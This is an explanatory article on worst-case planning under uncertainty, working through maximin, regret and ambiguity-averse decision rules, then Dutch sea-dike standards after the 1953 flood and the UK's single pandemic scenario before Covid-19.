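# Worst-case planning in security and risk management, and its use in governing AI

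## Chance, opponents and the rules for choosing under uncertainty

Worst-case planning means choosing protective measures to withstand the worst outcome within a stated range, rather than the outcome a planner expects on average. Engineers plan this way when they build a sea dike to hold back a flood of a given height. Nuclear regulators do so when they tell a plant how strong an attacking force its guards must repel, and AI companies have begun to do so when they decide whether to release a new model. The mathematics behind the practice was developed between the late 1920s and the 1980s, mostly in game theory, statistics and economics. People still disagree about when worst-case planning is sensible.

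Part of the dispute comes from using one phrase for different activities. A bank that expects a burglar to study its alarms and enter through the one window without a sensor is doing adversarial planning, which means planning against someone who observes the defence and picks the action that best exploits it. A bank that doubles its estimate of the chance of a fire, to be safe, is being generally pessimistic, because it has no opponent to justify the higher estimate. Both banks spend more on protection, but an argument that supports one may not support the other.

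### What the planner does not know

Decision theorists speak of risk when the probabilities of the possible outcomes are known, as they are for a casino's roulette wheel. They speak of uncertainty, in a narrower sense than the everyday one, when the planner can list what might happen but does not know the probabilities. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) starts from a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg that shows why the difference matters. Urn A holds 50 black balls and 50 red ones. Urn B also holds 100 balls, each black or red, but the mix is not disclosed. A correct bet on the colour of one drawn ball pays $100. People tend not to care which colour they bet on, but they would rather bet on urn A. No single probability of drawing black from urn B can account for this, because preferring urn A for both colours implies that black and red are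 each less likely than one half in urn B, yet their probabilities must add up to one.

Strategic uncertainty arises when the outcome depends on another person's choice. Suppose a bank's records show that nine burglars in ten came through the front door. Once the bank fits a better lock there, the records no longer reliably predict where burglars will enter, because burglars will notice the lock. They will choose their best response, the action that serves a player best given what the other player does. The chance of a break-in through the back window therefore depends partly on how the bank secures the front door.

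In all of these situations, a worst case exists only relative to a stated range of possibilities. The statistician Abraham Wald (1950) made this explicit in *Statistical Decision Functions*, where the planner must supply the range as part of the decision problem and cannot derive it from the calculation. One of his examples is a buyer who must accept or reject a shipment in which an unknown share of the units is defective. If that share can be anything up to 100 per cent, the worst case of accepting is that every unit is defective. If the buyer has good grounds to rule out more than 5 per cent, the worst case is that 5 per cent of the units are defective.

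Worst-case planning can break down when there is no limit on the possible choices. Wald describes a game in which two players each name a whole number and the higher number wins. The opponent can always name a higher number, so the worst outcome of every choice is losing, and comparing worst outcomes gives a player no reason to prefer one number over another.

### Four rules applied to one table

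A hypothetical planner must choose between three levels of protection against an event that may not happen, or may happen in a minor or major form. Each figure is the total cost, in any unit of money, of the measure and the damage it does not prevent.

| | Nothing happens | Minor event | Major event |
|---|---|---|---|
| No measure | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| Moderate measure | 10 | 15 | 60 |
| Heavy measure | 40 | 40 | 45 |

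A planner who knows the probabilities would naturally compare expected losses. A measure's expected loss is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability, or $\sum_s p(s)\,c(a,s)$, where $c(a,s)$ is the loss from measure $a$ in situation $s$ and $p(s)$ is the probability of that situation. Wald says the choice with the lowest average loss may be regarded as optimal when the probabilities exist and the planner knows them. Suppose the probabilities are 0.90 for no event, 0.08 for the minor event and 0.02 for the major one. Taking no measure then has an expected loss of 0.08 × 20 + 0.02 × 100 = 3.6. The expected loss is 11.4 for the moderate measure and 40.1 for the heavy one, so the planner takes no measure.

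Wald thought that in many problems the probabilities either do not exist or are unknown to the person deciding. For those problems he proposed ignoring probabilities and choosing the option whose largest possible loss, $\max_s c(a,s)$, is smallest. He called this a minimax solution because he measured outcomes as losses. The rule is more commonly called maximin, which describes the same choice when outcomes are measured as gains. In this example the largest possible losses are 100, 60 and 45, so the planner buys the heavy measure.

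In *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, Leonard Savage (1972) considered that form of the rule untenable. His example is a man with a ladder that may be defective. Buying a new ladder means a loss of 1. Using the old one means a loss of 10 from injuries if it is defective and a gain of 1 if it is sound. He can test the old ladder, but the test errs one time in ten. If he follows the test and the ladder is defective, his expected loss is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9, which is worse than the loss of 1 from simply buying a new ladder. Under maximin he therefore throws the old ladder away even if it passes the test.

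Savage instead proposed counting only the part of a loss that a better choice would have avoided. This part is now usually called regret (Savage disliked the word as too emotional), and the minimax regret rule is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest. The largest regret from following the test is 0.9, while the largest from throwing the ladder away is 2, which occurs if the ladder is sound, so under this rule the man follows the test.

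To calculate the regrets in the table, the planner subtracts the lowest cost in each column (0, 15 and 45) from every entry in that column. Taking no measure gives regrets of 0, 5 and 55, the moderate measure gives 10, 0 and 15, and the heavy measure gives 40, 25 and 0. The largest regrets are therefore 55, 15 and 40, and the planner chooses the moderate measure, which has the smallest of the three.

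Adding an option can change the regret rule's choice between the old ones, an objection that Savage attributes to Herman Chernoff. Suppose an insurer offers the planner a policy with total costs of 50, 50 and 5, the last being low because the policy pays out after a major event. The lowest possible cost in the last column falls from 45 to 5, and the largest regrets become 95, 55 and 40 for the original measures and 50 for the policy. The planner now switches from the moderate measure to the heavy one, even though he does not buy the policy. Savage answered that nobody claims the rule finds the best act, only that it is sometimes a practical rule of thumb. In the 1971 preface he was more critical, and listed minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of statistics.

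Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule applies when the decision maker has some knowledge of the probabilities but not full knowledge. She works out the expected result of each option under every probability distribution she cannot exclude, and judges the option by the worst of these results. In terms of loss, she minimises $\max_{p \in C} \sum_s p(s)\,c(a,s)$, where $C$ is the set of distributions she cannot exclude, here called the uncertainty set. The rule explains the preference for urn A. If she thinks urn B may hold anything from 40 to 60 black balls, a bet on either colour from urn B has a lowest expected value of $40, against $50 for urn A.

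Suppose the minor event in the table still has a probability of 0.08, the major event has a probability $q$ anywhere from 0.02 to 0.30, and otherwise nothing happens. The expected losses are then 1.6 + 100$q$ for no measure, 10.4 + 50$q$ for the moderate measure and 40 + 5$q$ for the heavy one. All three are highest at $q$ = 0.30.

| | Expected loss | Worst cost | Largest regret | Worst expected loss |
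|---|---|---|---|---|
| No measure | 3.6 | 100 | 55 | 31.6 |
| Moderate measure | 11.4 | 60 | 15 | 25.4 |
| Heavy measure | 40.1 | 45 | 40 | 41.5 |

The moderate measure has the lowest worst expected loss, 25.4.

Gilboa and Schmeidler also proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy a short list of conditions behaves as if following this rule with some such set. The distinctive condition is uncertainty aversion, which means that if two bets are equally attractive, a mixture of them is at least as attractive as either. For instance, tossing a fair coin to decide which colour to back in urn B turns a bet at unknown odds into an even one. The theorem is about consistency, so a planner cannot use it to find the right upper limit or to check whether 0.30 is right.

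### Opponents and nature

Suppose now that the event in the table is an attack, and that the attacker wants to make the planner's total cost as high as possible and sees which measure is in place before he acts. He will respond to each measure in whatever way costs the planner most, so having no measure will cost 100, the moderate measure 60 and the heavy measure 45. Choosing by worst outcomes is then a prediction of what the attacker will do, not pessimism, and the planner needs no probabilities to make it.

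The choice of the heavy measure is also stable if either side learns the other's plan. A planner who knew that a major attack was coming would still buy it, and an attacker who knew of the purchase would still choose the major attack. Wald regards such strategies as good because they are stable in this way. He credits John von Neumann with proving that a stable pair of strategies always exists when the players have exactly opposed interests and finitely many options, provided they may choose at random. Random choice matters because a single guard watching two doors always leaves one open, and an intruder who can see him will use it. If the guard chooses his door by tossing a coin, and the intruder knows about the coin but not how it fell, the intruder fails half the time. Later work on leader-follower games, in which one side commits to a plan and the other observes it and responds, applied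 this idea to airport patrols.

If the attacker's interests are merely different from the planner's, maximin can point to the wrong measure. Suppose the attacker is a thief who profits from the minor event and gains nothing from the major one. His best response to every measure is the minor event, which costs the planner 20, 15 or 40 depending on the measure. The planner should take the moderate measure, which has the lowest cost, rather than pay to prepare for a major attack that the thief has no wish to carry out.

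Wald set up his theory as a game between an experimenter and Nature, though he admitted that "we can hardly say that Nature wishes to maximize" the loss. He thought it "perhaps not unreasonable" to behave as if Nature did, since her choice is unknown. That is a thin justification, and Savage remarks that Wald never offered much more, beyond saying that the rule might appeal to some. Wald also showed that, under fairly general conditions, a maximin choice minimises expected loss under the least favourable probabilities. In the table, those probabilities put all the weight on the major event. A planner who buys the heavy measure against the weather is therefore acting as though the disaster were certain, even though there is no attacker to bring it about.

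Hubin (1980) points out that not knowing the probabilities does not by itself show that maximin is reasonable, because there are other ways to choose without them. One is to treat every situation as equally likely, which here gives averages of 40, 28.3 and 41.7 and favours the moderate measure. Hubin rejects that too, because it leads to contradictions when applied without restriction. A small version of this problem arises in the table if the planner splits "nothing happens" into five kinds of uneventful year and gives all seven situations equal weight. Taking no measure then becomes the cheapest option, at an average of 17.1 against 17.9 for the moderate measure, although nothing in the world has changed.

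### When a remote possibility decides the matter

The best-known attack on maximin comes from the economist John Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*. He was arguing against the philosopher John Rawls, who had used the rule to argue about justice, but the objection applies to any use of it. In Harsanyi's example, a New Yorker has two job offers. One is tedious, badly paid and in New York. The other is interesting, well paid and in Chicago, but he would have to fly there, with a small chance that the plane crashes. If only the worst outcome counts, he must take the New York job, however much better the Chicago job is.

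The same thing happens in the table if the probability of the major event falls from 0.02 to one in a million. The expected loss of doing nothing drops to about 1.6, while that of the heavy measure stays at about 40. A planner using maximin still chooses the heavy measure, because maximin doesn't take probability into account.

The usual reply is that the planner should first limit the range of events and then apply the rule to those that remain. Savage held a similar view. He found his own version of the rule acceptable mainly when the situations that determine the result do not seem "nearly incredible" to common sense, and he would let an investigator leave out opinions that colleagues would find utterly absurd. If the major event is removed from the table, the worst costs are 20, 15 and 40, and maximin selects the moderate measure.

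The reply works, but it requires the planner to judge that the major event is too unlikely to matter, and maximin was supposed to make that kind of judgement unnecessary. The choice between a measure costing 10 and one costing 40 now depends on whether the column for that event stays in the table. Political arguments about worst cases, including those over terrorism after 2001, are often about whether such an event should be considered at all.

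An uncertainty set lets the planner state the judgement as a number instead of a yes or no. With the minor event's probability still at 0.08, doing nothing has the lowest worst-case expected loss as long as the upper limit on the major event's probability is below 0.176. The moderate measure is best from there to about 0.66, and the heavy one is best above that. A one-in-a-million event can stay in the table and barely affect the result, which largely answers Harsanyi's example. But someone has to defend the upper limit. If nobody can, and the planner therefore allows every possible set of probabilities, the major event could be certain, and the rule gives the same answer as maximin.

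## Dutch sea dikes: weighing a flood's likelihood against the cost of protection

On 1 February 1953 a storm drove the North Sea through the dikes of the south-western Netherlands. The flood killed 1,835 people and forced more than 72,000 from their homes, according to the final report of the Delta Committee (1962). The government had set up the Committee, also known as the Delta Commission, within three weeks of the disaster to advise on how to prevent another, and therefore on how high sea dikes should be. Until a few decades earlier, engineers had built dikes to withstand the highest flood recorded at that spot. In 1953 the water at Hook of Holland, near Rotterdam, reached 3.85 metres above the national datum, which is roughly mean sea level. The previous record, from 1894, was 3.28 metres.

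Unlike a burglar, a storm does not change course because someone has raised a dike, so old tide readings remain evidence about future floods after the work is done. Dams can raise the water elsewhere, and the Committee added up to 40 centimetres to its levels near the planned dams, but engineers can calculate that effect in advance. A low stretch of dike is still dangerous even though no opponent is looking for it, because a storm presses on every stretch at once.

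The Committee began with a worst case. Of the 3.85 metres, the tide accounted for 0.81 and the storm for 3.04. The storm's contribution had peaked at 3.30 metres a few hours before high water, and two weeks earlier the storm could have met a tide 0.44 metres higher. If its peak had coincided with that higher tide, the water would have risen about 0.7 metres further. A longer storm, or one on a worse track, could have raised it more. The Committee took 5 metres above datum as its starting point, but it found no absolute maximum for a storm flood. One can imagine a flood higher than any dike, so the planners also had to ask how likely each height was and what protection against it would cost.

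### When another centimetre stops paying

In *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention*, the mathematician David van Dantzig (1956) answered that question for the Committee. He looked for the height at which the cost of raising a dike further equals the flood losses that the extra height prevents. The simplest version of his model covers one low-lying area surrounded by a dike and makes four assumptions.

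- Raising the dike by $X$ metres costs $kX$. Starting the work also costs a fixed sum, but that sum is the same for every height and does not affect the choice between them.
- The sea now tops the dike with probability $p_0$ a year. Raising the dike reduces this to $p_0e^{-aX}$, so each extra metre cuts the probability by the same proportion.
- A flood destroys everything of value behind the dike, worth $V$. Water below the top does no damage.
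- The planner discounts future losses at a rate $d$ a year.

The expected loss in any year is $p_0Ve^{-aX}$. Van Dantzig treated the problem as one of insurance, in which the country sets aside a fund whose interest covers this average loss every year. The fund must hold the yearly loss divided by $d$, so the total cost is

$$C(X) = kX + \frac{p_0Ve^{-aX}}{d}.$$

The total is lowest where its derivative is zero, which means that

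$$k = \frac{a\,p_0Ve^{-aX}}{d}.$$

The left side is the cost of another metre, and the right side is the rate at which extra height reduces future losses. Solving for $X$ gives

$$X = \frac{1}{a}\ln\frac{a\,p_0V}{dk}.$$

If the fraction is below one, the logarithm is negative and the dike is already high enough.

Suppose that a dike has a 1-in-100 chance of flooding each year ($p_0$ = 0.01) and protects property worth 20 billion. Raising it costs 0.2 billion a metre, and the discount rate is 0.04. We take $a$ to be 2.3 per metre, so each metre makes a flood about ten times less likely. The fraction is 57.5, its logarithm is 4.05, and the best increase is 1.76 metres. The table compares this increase with other choices, with costs in millions.

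| Increase in height | Yearly chance of flood | Building cost | Discounted flood losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100 | 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 1.00 m | 1 in 1,000 | 200 | 501 | 701 |
| 1.76 m | 1 in 5,750 | 352 | 87 | 439 |
| 2.50 m | 1 in 31,000 | 500 | 16 | 516 |

Building the dike about 75 centimetres too low adds 262 million to the total, while building it too high by about the same amount adds only 77 million. A planner unsure of the inputs therefore has reason to favour a higher dike, even without any special aversion to disasters.

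Doubling $V$ to 40 billion raises the best height by only about 0.3 metres. Each extra 0.3 metres halves the chance of a flood, so the higher dike brings the expected loss back to where it was. The expected yearly loss at the best height is $dk/a$, here about 3.5 million, whatever the property is worth. The planner therefore keeps building until the flood probability falls to the break-even level, $dk/(aV)$, where a little more height is worth exactly what it costs.

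In *Optimal safety standards for dike-ring areas*, the economist Eijgenraam (2006) found a similarly weak effect with real figures. For an area near Rotterdam with 210,000 inhabitants, assuming 50% more damage changed the best first increase in dike height from 61 to 67 centimetres.

Van Dantzig knew most of his inputs only roughly. He therefore chose the dike height that would minimise cost if the uncertain constants took their worst realistic values, and called this a minimax problem. He still weighted floods by their probability and applied the worst case only to the uncertain constants. The method resembles the rule that Gilboa and Schmeidler later formalised, with the ranges of the constants serving as the uncertainty set. When he set every constant for central Holland to its worst value at once, the dikes had to withstand water 6.73 metres above datum. He thought that combination "rather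 pessimistic" and considered about 6 metres safe enough.

### Why the Committee stopped at five metres

The Committee chose 5 metres at Hook of Holland as the design level for central Holland, the low-lying region that includes Amsterdam, Rotterdam and The Hague. It estimated that the sea would exceed this level about once in 10,000 years on average, a 1 per cent chance per century. Less was at stake in the south-west, so the Committee accepted a chance of about 1 in 4,000 a year there, which lowered the design level by about 30 centimetres.

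*How High is High Enough?* (Kruizinga and Lewis, 2018) reconstructs the argument behind these figures from the Committee's minutes and letters. Van Dantzig and his colleague Koos Kriens wanted central Holland to be safe against a flood with a yearly probability of 1 in 125,000, which meant a level of 6 to 6.5 metres. The engineer Pierre de Blocq van Kuffeler objected that their model treated any water above the design level as a total disaster, when a brief excess might do no damage. According to Eijgenraam, the Committee guessed that floods would be 12.5 times rarer than water above the design level. If so, a dike built for the 1-in-10,000 level would give the 1-in-125,000 protection the mathematicians wanted.

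Later evidence counts against the guess. Dikes can also fail before water reaches the top, for instance when the ground beneath them becomes saturated. Eijgenraam reports that preliminary Dutch research found many such weaknesses. He also cites New Orleans, where flood defences collapsed under water pressure long before the water could have flowed over them.

Money also influenced the choice. De Blocq van Kuffeler thought that recommending 7.5 metres would mean nothing was built, even if science and economics supported it. The minutes for April 1953 already include the 5-metre figure, two months before the Committee turned to van Dantzig, and Kruizinga and Lewis conclude that the standard was almost as arbitrary as the old practice of building a bit higher than before. This seems too harsh. An early extrapolation by the engineer Pieter Wemelsfelder had put the 1-in-10,000 level at 5.2 metres,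 and van Dantzig's institute accepted 5 metres as an estimate of it, "although on the low side". The Delta Committee also used the economic calculations to rule out 4.5 metres or less, but it never showed that a sixth metre would cost more than it was worth. The interim reports left out this dispute, so Parliament did not hear about it before passing the Delta Law.

### Estimating a flood that nobody has seen

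The 1-in-10,000 figure came from about a century of measurements. In 1939 Wemelsfelder noticed that high tides at Hook of Holland fell close to a straight line when he plotted their height against the logarithm of their frequency. The exponential in van Dantzig's formula comes from that line. The water had passed 3 metres only twice between 1859 and 1958, so the Committee had to extend the line far beyond the data to reach 5 metres.

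The highest floods tended to lie above the line, so van Dantzig's institute also analysed a group of storms that had followed similar paths. This raised the extra height needed to halve a flood's probability from 21 to 25 centimetres, which makes a flood two metres above the starting point of the extrapolation nearly three times as likely. Van Dantzig accepted that nobody had grounds to expect the line to hold in the long run, but he saw nothing better to use because reliable records began only in 1888.

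The Committee could partly check its 5-metre level against its worst plausible storm, which it had worked out from tides and weather rather than from frequencies. The check made 5 metres physically credible but could not show how often such a flood would occur. The Committee called its curve a "working-line" and, according to Dienst Getijdewateren's *De Basispeilen langs de Nederlandse kust*, advised further research because the levels were uncertain. Eijgenraam reports that experts in 2001 still put the 1-in-10,000 level at Hook of Holland at about the same height, 5.10 metres. That is reassuring about the calculation, but another forty years of tides cannot confirm a frequency of once in 10,000 years. The Dutch public health institute said in 2004 that the standard was impossible to verify.

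The cost formula limits the effect of such errors. If the true flood probability in the illustrative case were three times the estimate at every height, the best dike would be about half a metre higher. The extra height would add roughly 100 million to a building cost of 352 million, which is a large sum but small compared with the 20 billion at risk.

### Pricing lives, or limiting the risk of death

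So far $V$ has covered only property. Van Dantzig considered pricing a life from what the state already spent on preventing other accidents, but found that those sums varied enormously. Any price that people would accept as a general norm would barely raise the dikes, because their optimal height depends on the logarithm of $V$. He doubled the material loss to cover deaths, social disruption and the value of staying in control, and said that the responsible authorities should decide the factor, since science could not settle it. He also doubted whether an average was a suitable guide when one flood might threaten the country's existence.

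The Delta Committee held that money could not really express grief and loss of life, and left them out of its economic calculations. Some members objected to the approach because it gave richer places better protection, and they believed a villager was entitled to the same safety as a resident of Rotterdam. According to Kruizinga and Lewis, Van Dantzig and Kriens replied by comparing the dikes with the government's campaign against polio, arguing that the Committee was proposing to spend much less for each life it might save.

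Since 2017, Dutch law has addressed the villager's complaint by setting a minimum level of safety for everyone. By 2050 at the latest, nobody living behind the dikes may face a yearly risk of death from flooding above 1 in 100,000, according to the Delta Programme, the national programme for flood protection. Figures in TU Delft's *Safety Standards* put the average risk of death in Dutch traffic at about 4 in 100,000 a year. To apply the limit, engineers multiply the yearly probability of a flood at a given spot by the chance that a person there would die in it. If that chance is 1 in 100, the flood probability may be at most 1 in 1,000 a year.

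The standard is stricter where a flood could kill many people or cause great economic damage. ENW's *Fundamentals of Flood Protection*, a Dutch technical guide, lists the basic level of protection, cost-benefit analysis and the risk of large numbers of deaths as grounds for the standards. Rich and crowded areas therefore still get better dikes, but property values can no longer justify giving anyone less than the basic level. Delta Programme's *What are the consequences of the new policy* explains that the law now states its standards as probabilities of flooding instead of water levels, so even a high dike can fail the standard if it is too likely to collapse before the water reaches the top.

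### Planning to raise the dikes again

Van Dantzig estimated that the dikes would lose about 0.7 metres of height a century relative to the sea, because the land was sinking, the dikes were settling and Greenland's melting ice was raising the sea level. His full model therefore included regular work to restore the lost height.

Eijgenraam found a mistake in van Dantzig's plan. Restoring a dike to its old height above the sea restores the old flood probability, but if the country has grown richer, each flood destroys more. The expected loss should stay within fixed limits, so the flood probability has to fall as wealth grows. Because starting work is expensive, the cheapest policy is to let the expected loss rise to an upper limit and then raise the dike by a large amount at once. With van Dantzig's pessimistic figures for central Holland, the later increases become 129 centimetres every 73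 years, compared with 75 centimetres every 75 years in his plan.

Both forecasts behind those figures turned out wrong. The sea at Hook of Holland rose about 22 centimetres a century relative to the land, compared with 1 metre in van Dantzig's pessimistic case, and the economy grew by about 3.8 per cent a year instead of 2. The errors largely cancelled out, so Eijgenraam's best first increase in dike height changed only from 236 to 233 centimetres. He concluded that the legal standard for central Holland looked very low, but he had to use 1950s estimates of damage and building costs because he could find no reliable recent ones.

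Planners can tolerate bad forecasts if they can correct for them later. For the area near Rotterdam, Eijgenraam calculated what happens if the government prepares for a middling climate scenario and the sea then rises as slowly as in the mildest one. The dikes are first raised by 61 centimetres when 46 would have been enough. But the next increase can wait 113 years instead of 53, and the mistake adds only 54 million euros to a total of 913 million. Underestimating the rise would be more dangerous, because people would face a higher flood risk until someone noticed the mistake and builders finished raising the dikes.

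Dutch planners now make this correction routinely. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) cites Dutch flood protection as an example of a "monitor-and-adapt" approach, which it contrasts with predicting the most likely future and preparing for that. A national commissioner proposes measures every year, and the authorities check each stretch of dike against the standards. The law sets a limit value, which is the minimum standard, and a stricter signal value, as PreventionWeb's *Implementing new safety norms in the Netherlands* notes. The signal value lets managers start preparing repairs before a dike falls below the minimum.

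The early warning is necessary because dike work is slow. In 2001, the yearly chance of water exceeding the level that the dikes must withstand in the area near Rotterdam was already about twice the legal maximum of 1 in 2,000. Eijgenraam expected it to double again by 2015, the earliest year the builders could finish.

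## The United Kingdom's reasonable worst-case scenarios before Covid-19

Unlike the Delta Committee, which planned for one hazard it could measure in metres, the British government has to compare floods with power cuts, terrorist attacks and epidemics, and decide how far to prepare for each. It does so in the classified National Security Risk Assessment and publishes a version called the National Risk Register. The 2019 assessment included a scenario in which an influenza pandemic would kill 820,000 people in the UK. Covid-19 arrived a few months later and killed far fewer, but the government still had to abandon most of its pandemic plan.

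### One scenario for each risk

For each risk, a government department writes a reasonable worst-case scenario, the worst plausible form of the risk after excluding forms judged too unlikely. Under guidance from 2019, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) released as evidence, departments were asked for a "challenging yet plausible" version. The scenario gives hospitals, councils and emergency services the same figures to plan with.

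Officials leave out risks that fall below a minimum likelihood. According to the Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), to be included in 2014 and 2016 a risk needed at least a 1-in-20,000 chance of happening in the next five years, or about 1 in 100,000 a year. In 2019 it needed a 1-in-100,000 chance over one to two years.

The department then estimates how likely the scenario is and how much harm it would do. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, which accompanied the 2023 register, explains the scoring. For accidents and natural hazards, the department estimates the chance of the scenario happening at least once in five years. For malicious risks such as terrorism, the period is two years because these threats change faster. Analysts combine the attackers' intent, their capability and the vulnerability of their targets into one percentage, which cannot show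 how attackers would adapt to new defences.

Departments score the harm from 0 to 5 on each of seven dimensions, including human welfare, essential services and the economy, and combine the results into one impact score. They then place the risk on a matrix, a grid with likelihood on one axis and impact on the other. A risk one step higher on the likelihood scale is about five times as likely. The matrix makes very different risks easy to compare, but the two time periods distort the comparison. An attack with a 4 per cent chance over two years gets the same likelihood score as an accident with a 4 per cent chance over five, although the attack is about two and a half times as likely in any one year.

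The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), which came out on 14 July, keeps the main features of this method. Its companion, *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), uses the same two periods and seven dimensions, with an overall impact score from 1 to 5. The register has 87 separate risks and 8 linked scenarios. The linked scenarios are for risks that take several forms, such as flooding from the sea, rivers and heavy rain. In 2023 the Cabinet Office allowed additional scenarios if they would cause substantially different harm or need significantly different planning. Officials already had two scenarios for infectious disease before Covid-19, but neither resembled that pandemic.

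### 820,000 deaths or 200

One scenario was an influenza pandemic, and the other was an outbreak of some other new disease. Hallett gives the figures from three successive assessments.

| Assessment | Influenza: deaths | Influenza: people ill | Other new disease: deaths | Other new disease: people ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | half the population | 200 | 2,000 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | half the population | 101 to 1,000 | 2,000 to 10,000 |
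| 2019 | 820,000 | half the population | 200 | 2,000 |

The government's 2011 pandemic strategy used similar assumptions for influenza. Half the population would fall ill and up to 2.5 per cent of those people would die, or 837,500 people in a population of 67 million. For the other scenario, an outbreak of a new disease, officials used data from the SARS outbreak of 2002–03, which killed 774 people worldwide. Their expert committee had advised in 2013 that such an outbreak was likely, but that the committee could not estimate its likelihood or impact more precisely. The assessments nevertheless included a figure for deaths, and planners took that figure to mean that only influenza could cause a pandemic.

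When Matt Hancock became health secretary in July 2018, he received a briefing note that put the likelihood of a pandemic at 3 per cent a year, based on three pandemics in the twentieth century. It put deaths in the reasonable worst case at 750,000. A 3 per cent yearly chance is about 14 per cent over five years, but the 3 per cent covers any influenza pandemic, including those far less deadly than the worst case. By the Inquiry's approximate figures, the pandemics that began in 1918, 1957 and 1968 killed 228,000, 5,000 and 37,500 people in the UK. Multiplying the note's two figures gives an expected 22,500 deaths a year, whereas the three pandemics averaged about 2,700 a year over the century. Population growth explains only a little of the difference.

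Dame Deirdre Hine had warned of a similar confusion in her 2010 review of the response to the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which killed 457 people in the UK by the official count. Her review recorded unease that people would read a reasonable worst case as a prediction rather than as one scenario to plan for. The 2011 strategy, which followed her review, called for plans that could adapt to a wide range of scenarios, but Hallett found that in practice it prepared the country for only one.

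### Why a severe scenario did not cover a milder pandemic

By June 2023 the UK had officially recorded over 225,000 deaths involving Covid-19, about a quarter of the number in the 2019 influenza scenario. Lockdowns and vaccines reduced the toll, but deaths would probably have stayed below the scenario's number even without them. The Inquiry estimates that between 0.67 and 1.18 per cent of infected people died. At those rates, roughly 400,000 to 710,000 people would have died if 90 per cent of the population had caught the virus, though overwhelmed hospitals could have made the number higher.

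A dike that holds back a five-metre flood also holds back a four-metre one, so Dutch planners could prepare for many floods by planning for a high one. Diseases differ in how many people they kill, but also in how they spread, whether they spread before symptoms appear, and whether drugs can treat them. Preparing for a deadlier disease is therefore enough for a milder one only if the preparations include everything the milder one requires.

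The influenza preparations did not include contact tracing, which means finding and isolating the people whom a patient may have infected. The influenza scenario assumed no countermeasures at all. The scenario for other new diseases assumed that basic contact tracing would stop the outbreak at about 2,000 cases. Officials had therefore planned for tracing only in a small outbreak. Covid-19 called for tracing on a huge scale, along with mass testing and quarantine. Raising the influenza scenario from 820,000 deaths to a million would have given planners a reason to add hospital beds, but not to build a tracing system.

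Hallett lists this reliance on a single pandemic scenario as the first of five flaws in the risk assessments. Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office unit responsible for them, told the Inquiry that her staff did not have the capacity to prepare multiple pandemic scenarios. She argued that no government could plan for everything, so the system relied on general capabilities that it could adapt quickly. That principle is sensible, but the country lacked some of those capabilities, including a tracing system that could grow to national scale. According to repeated assessments since 2008, the health department also had a national plan for SARS, but the Inquiry asked for it and never received one.

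Some witnesses and departments called Covid-19 a "black swan", an event that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. Hallett rejects this because there had already been serious outbreaks of SARS and MERS, which are also caused by coronaviruses. In 2015 a single traveller returning from the Middle East started a large MERS outbreak in South Korean hospitals. She accepts that influenza was the greatest risk and that nobody could expect full readiness for an unknown disease on this scale, but she criticises officials for not considering such a disease at all.

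Officials left out a coronavirus pandemic because they assumed that influenza could represent every kind of pandemic. The likelihood cut-off of 1 in 100,000 probably did not exclude it. Jimmy Whitworth, one of the Inquiry's experts on infectious disease, said that one had been a "reasonable bet" before 2020, which puts its likelihood far above the cut-off.

### Planning for deaths instead of preventing them

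The second flaw was that officials planned for the effects of the disease but gave little thought to stopping its spread. The 2011 strategy assumed that containing a new virus would almost certainly be impossible. It aimed to "cope with" 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in as little as 15 weeks, perhaps half of them within three weeks. The government would encourage healthy people to carry on as normal for as long as possible while taking basic precautions.

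Hancock told the Inquiry that this was a bigger mistake than preparing for the wrong virus. He had been responsible for the strategy for about 18 months before the pandemic, so he had some interest in blaming a doctrine he had inherited. But his predecessor, Jeremy Hunt, agreed, and England's chief medical officer, Christopher Whitty, said he "half" agreed. Whitty believed officials had given too little thought to stopping a pandemic but were right to have a plan for when everything else failed.

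Estimating deaths without countermeasures is a sensible first step, because planners need the figure to judge what a countermeasure would be worth. Van Dantzig used flood losses in the same way. British officials left countermeasures out of the influenza scenario because their effect was hard to predict, and then treated the resulting deaths as something the country would have to manage. Mark Walport, the government's chief scientific adviser, had pointed to the problem in October 2013, when he wrote to the prime minister that departments used the risk assessment fairly well for handling emergencies but less consistently for preventing them. He raised it twice more in 2014, and told the Inquiry that he was "beginning to sound like a broken record".

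The third flaw, partly a result of the neglect of prevention, was that the assessments paid too little attention to how one emergency, or the response to it, can cause another. Officials had not planned for a lockdown, so they had not studied what it would do to schools or the economy. In April 2022, a government board noted that there was still no full risk assessment for such measures, although lockdown had contributed to a 25 per cent fall in GDP between February and April 2020.

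Fourth, the assessments included little about people who were vulnerable because of poverty rather than age or illness. Fifth, the assessments were only weakly linked to what the country could do in an emergency. Hallett argues that officials should use the risks to decide which capabilities to build, then recalculate the risks to account for those capabilities. For example, a virus is less dangerous to a country that can test and trace on a large scale.

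### The government's response

In July 2024 Hallett recommended that the government stop relying on single reasonable worst-case scenarios, assess a wider range of scenarios for each risk, and consider ways to prevent or limit the harm. The Royal Academy of Engineering had already recommended using a range of scenarios in a 2021 review for the government. The government replied in January 2025. In a progress report that July, the UK Government (2025) promised a review of the method, including how to give additional scenarios more prominence. It had also set up expert groups to challenge departments' assumptions and begun work with the Academy to trial assessing capabilities against a broader range of scenarios.

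A year later the review was still under way. The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), a progress report from July 2026, says that officials are considering multiple scenarios and will start applying the lessons in 2027. For now they still prepare a single reasonable worst case for most risks. The pandemic scenario is no longer limited to influenza, and the planning behind it covers five routes of transmission, but planners still have one main set of figures to prepare for. The 2026 guide describes an unknown disease that makes up to half the population ill, with a 5 to 25 per cent chance of occurring within five years, and adds that the share who fall ill could be higher or lower.

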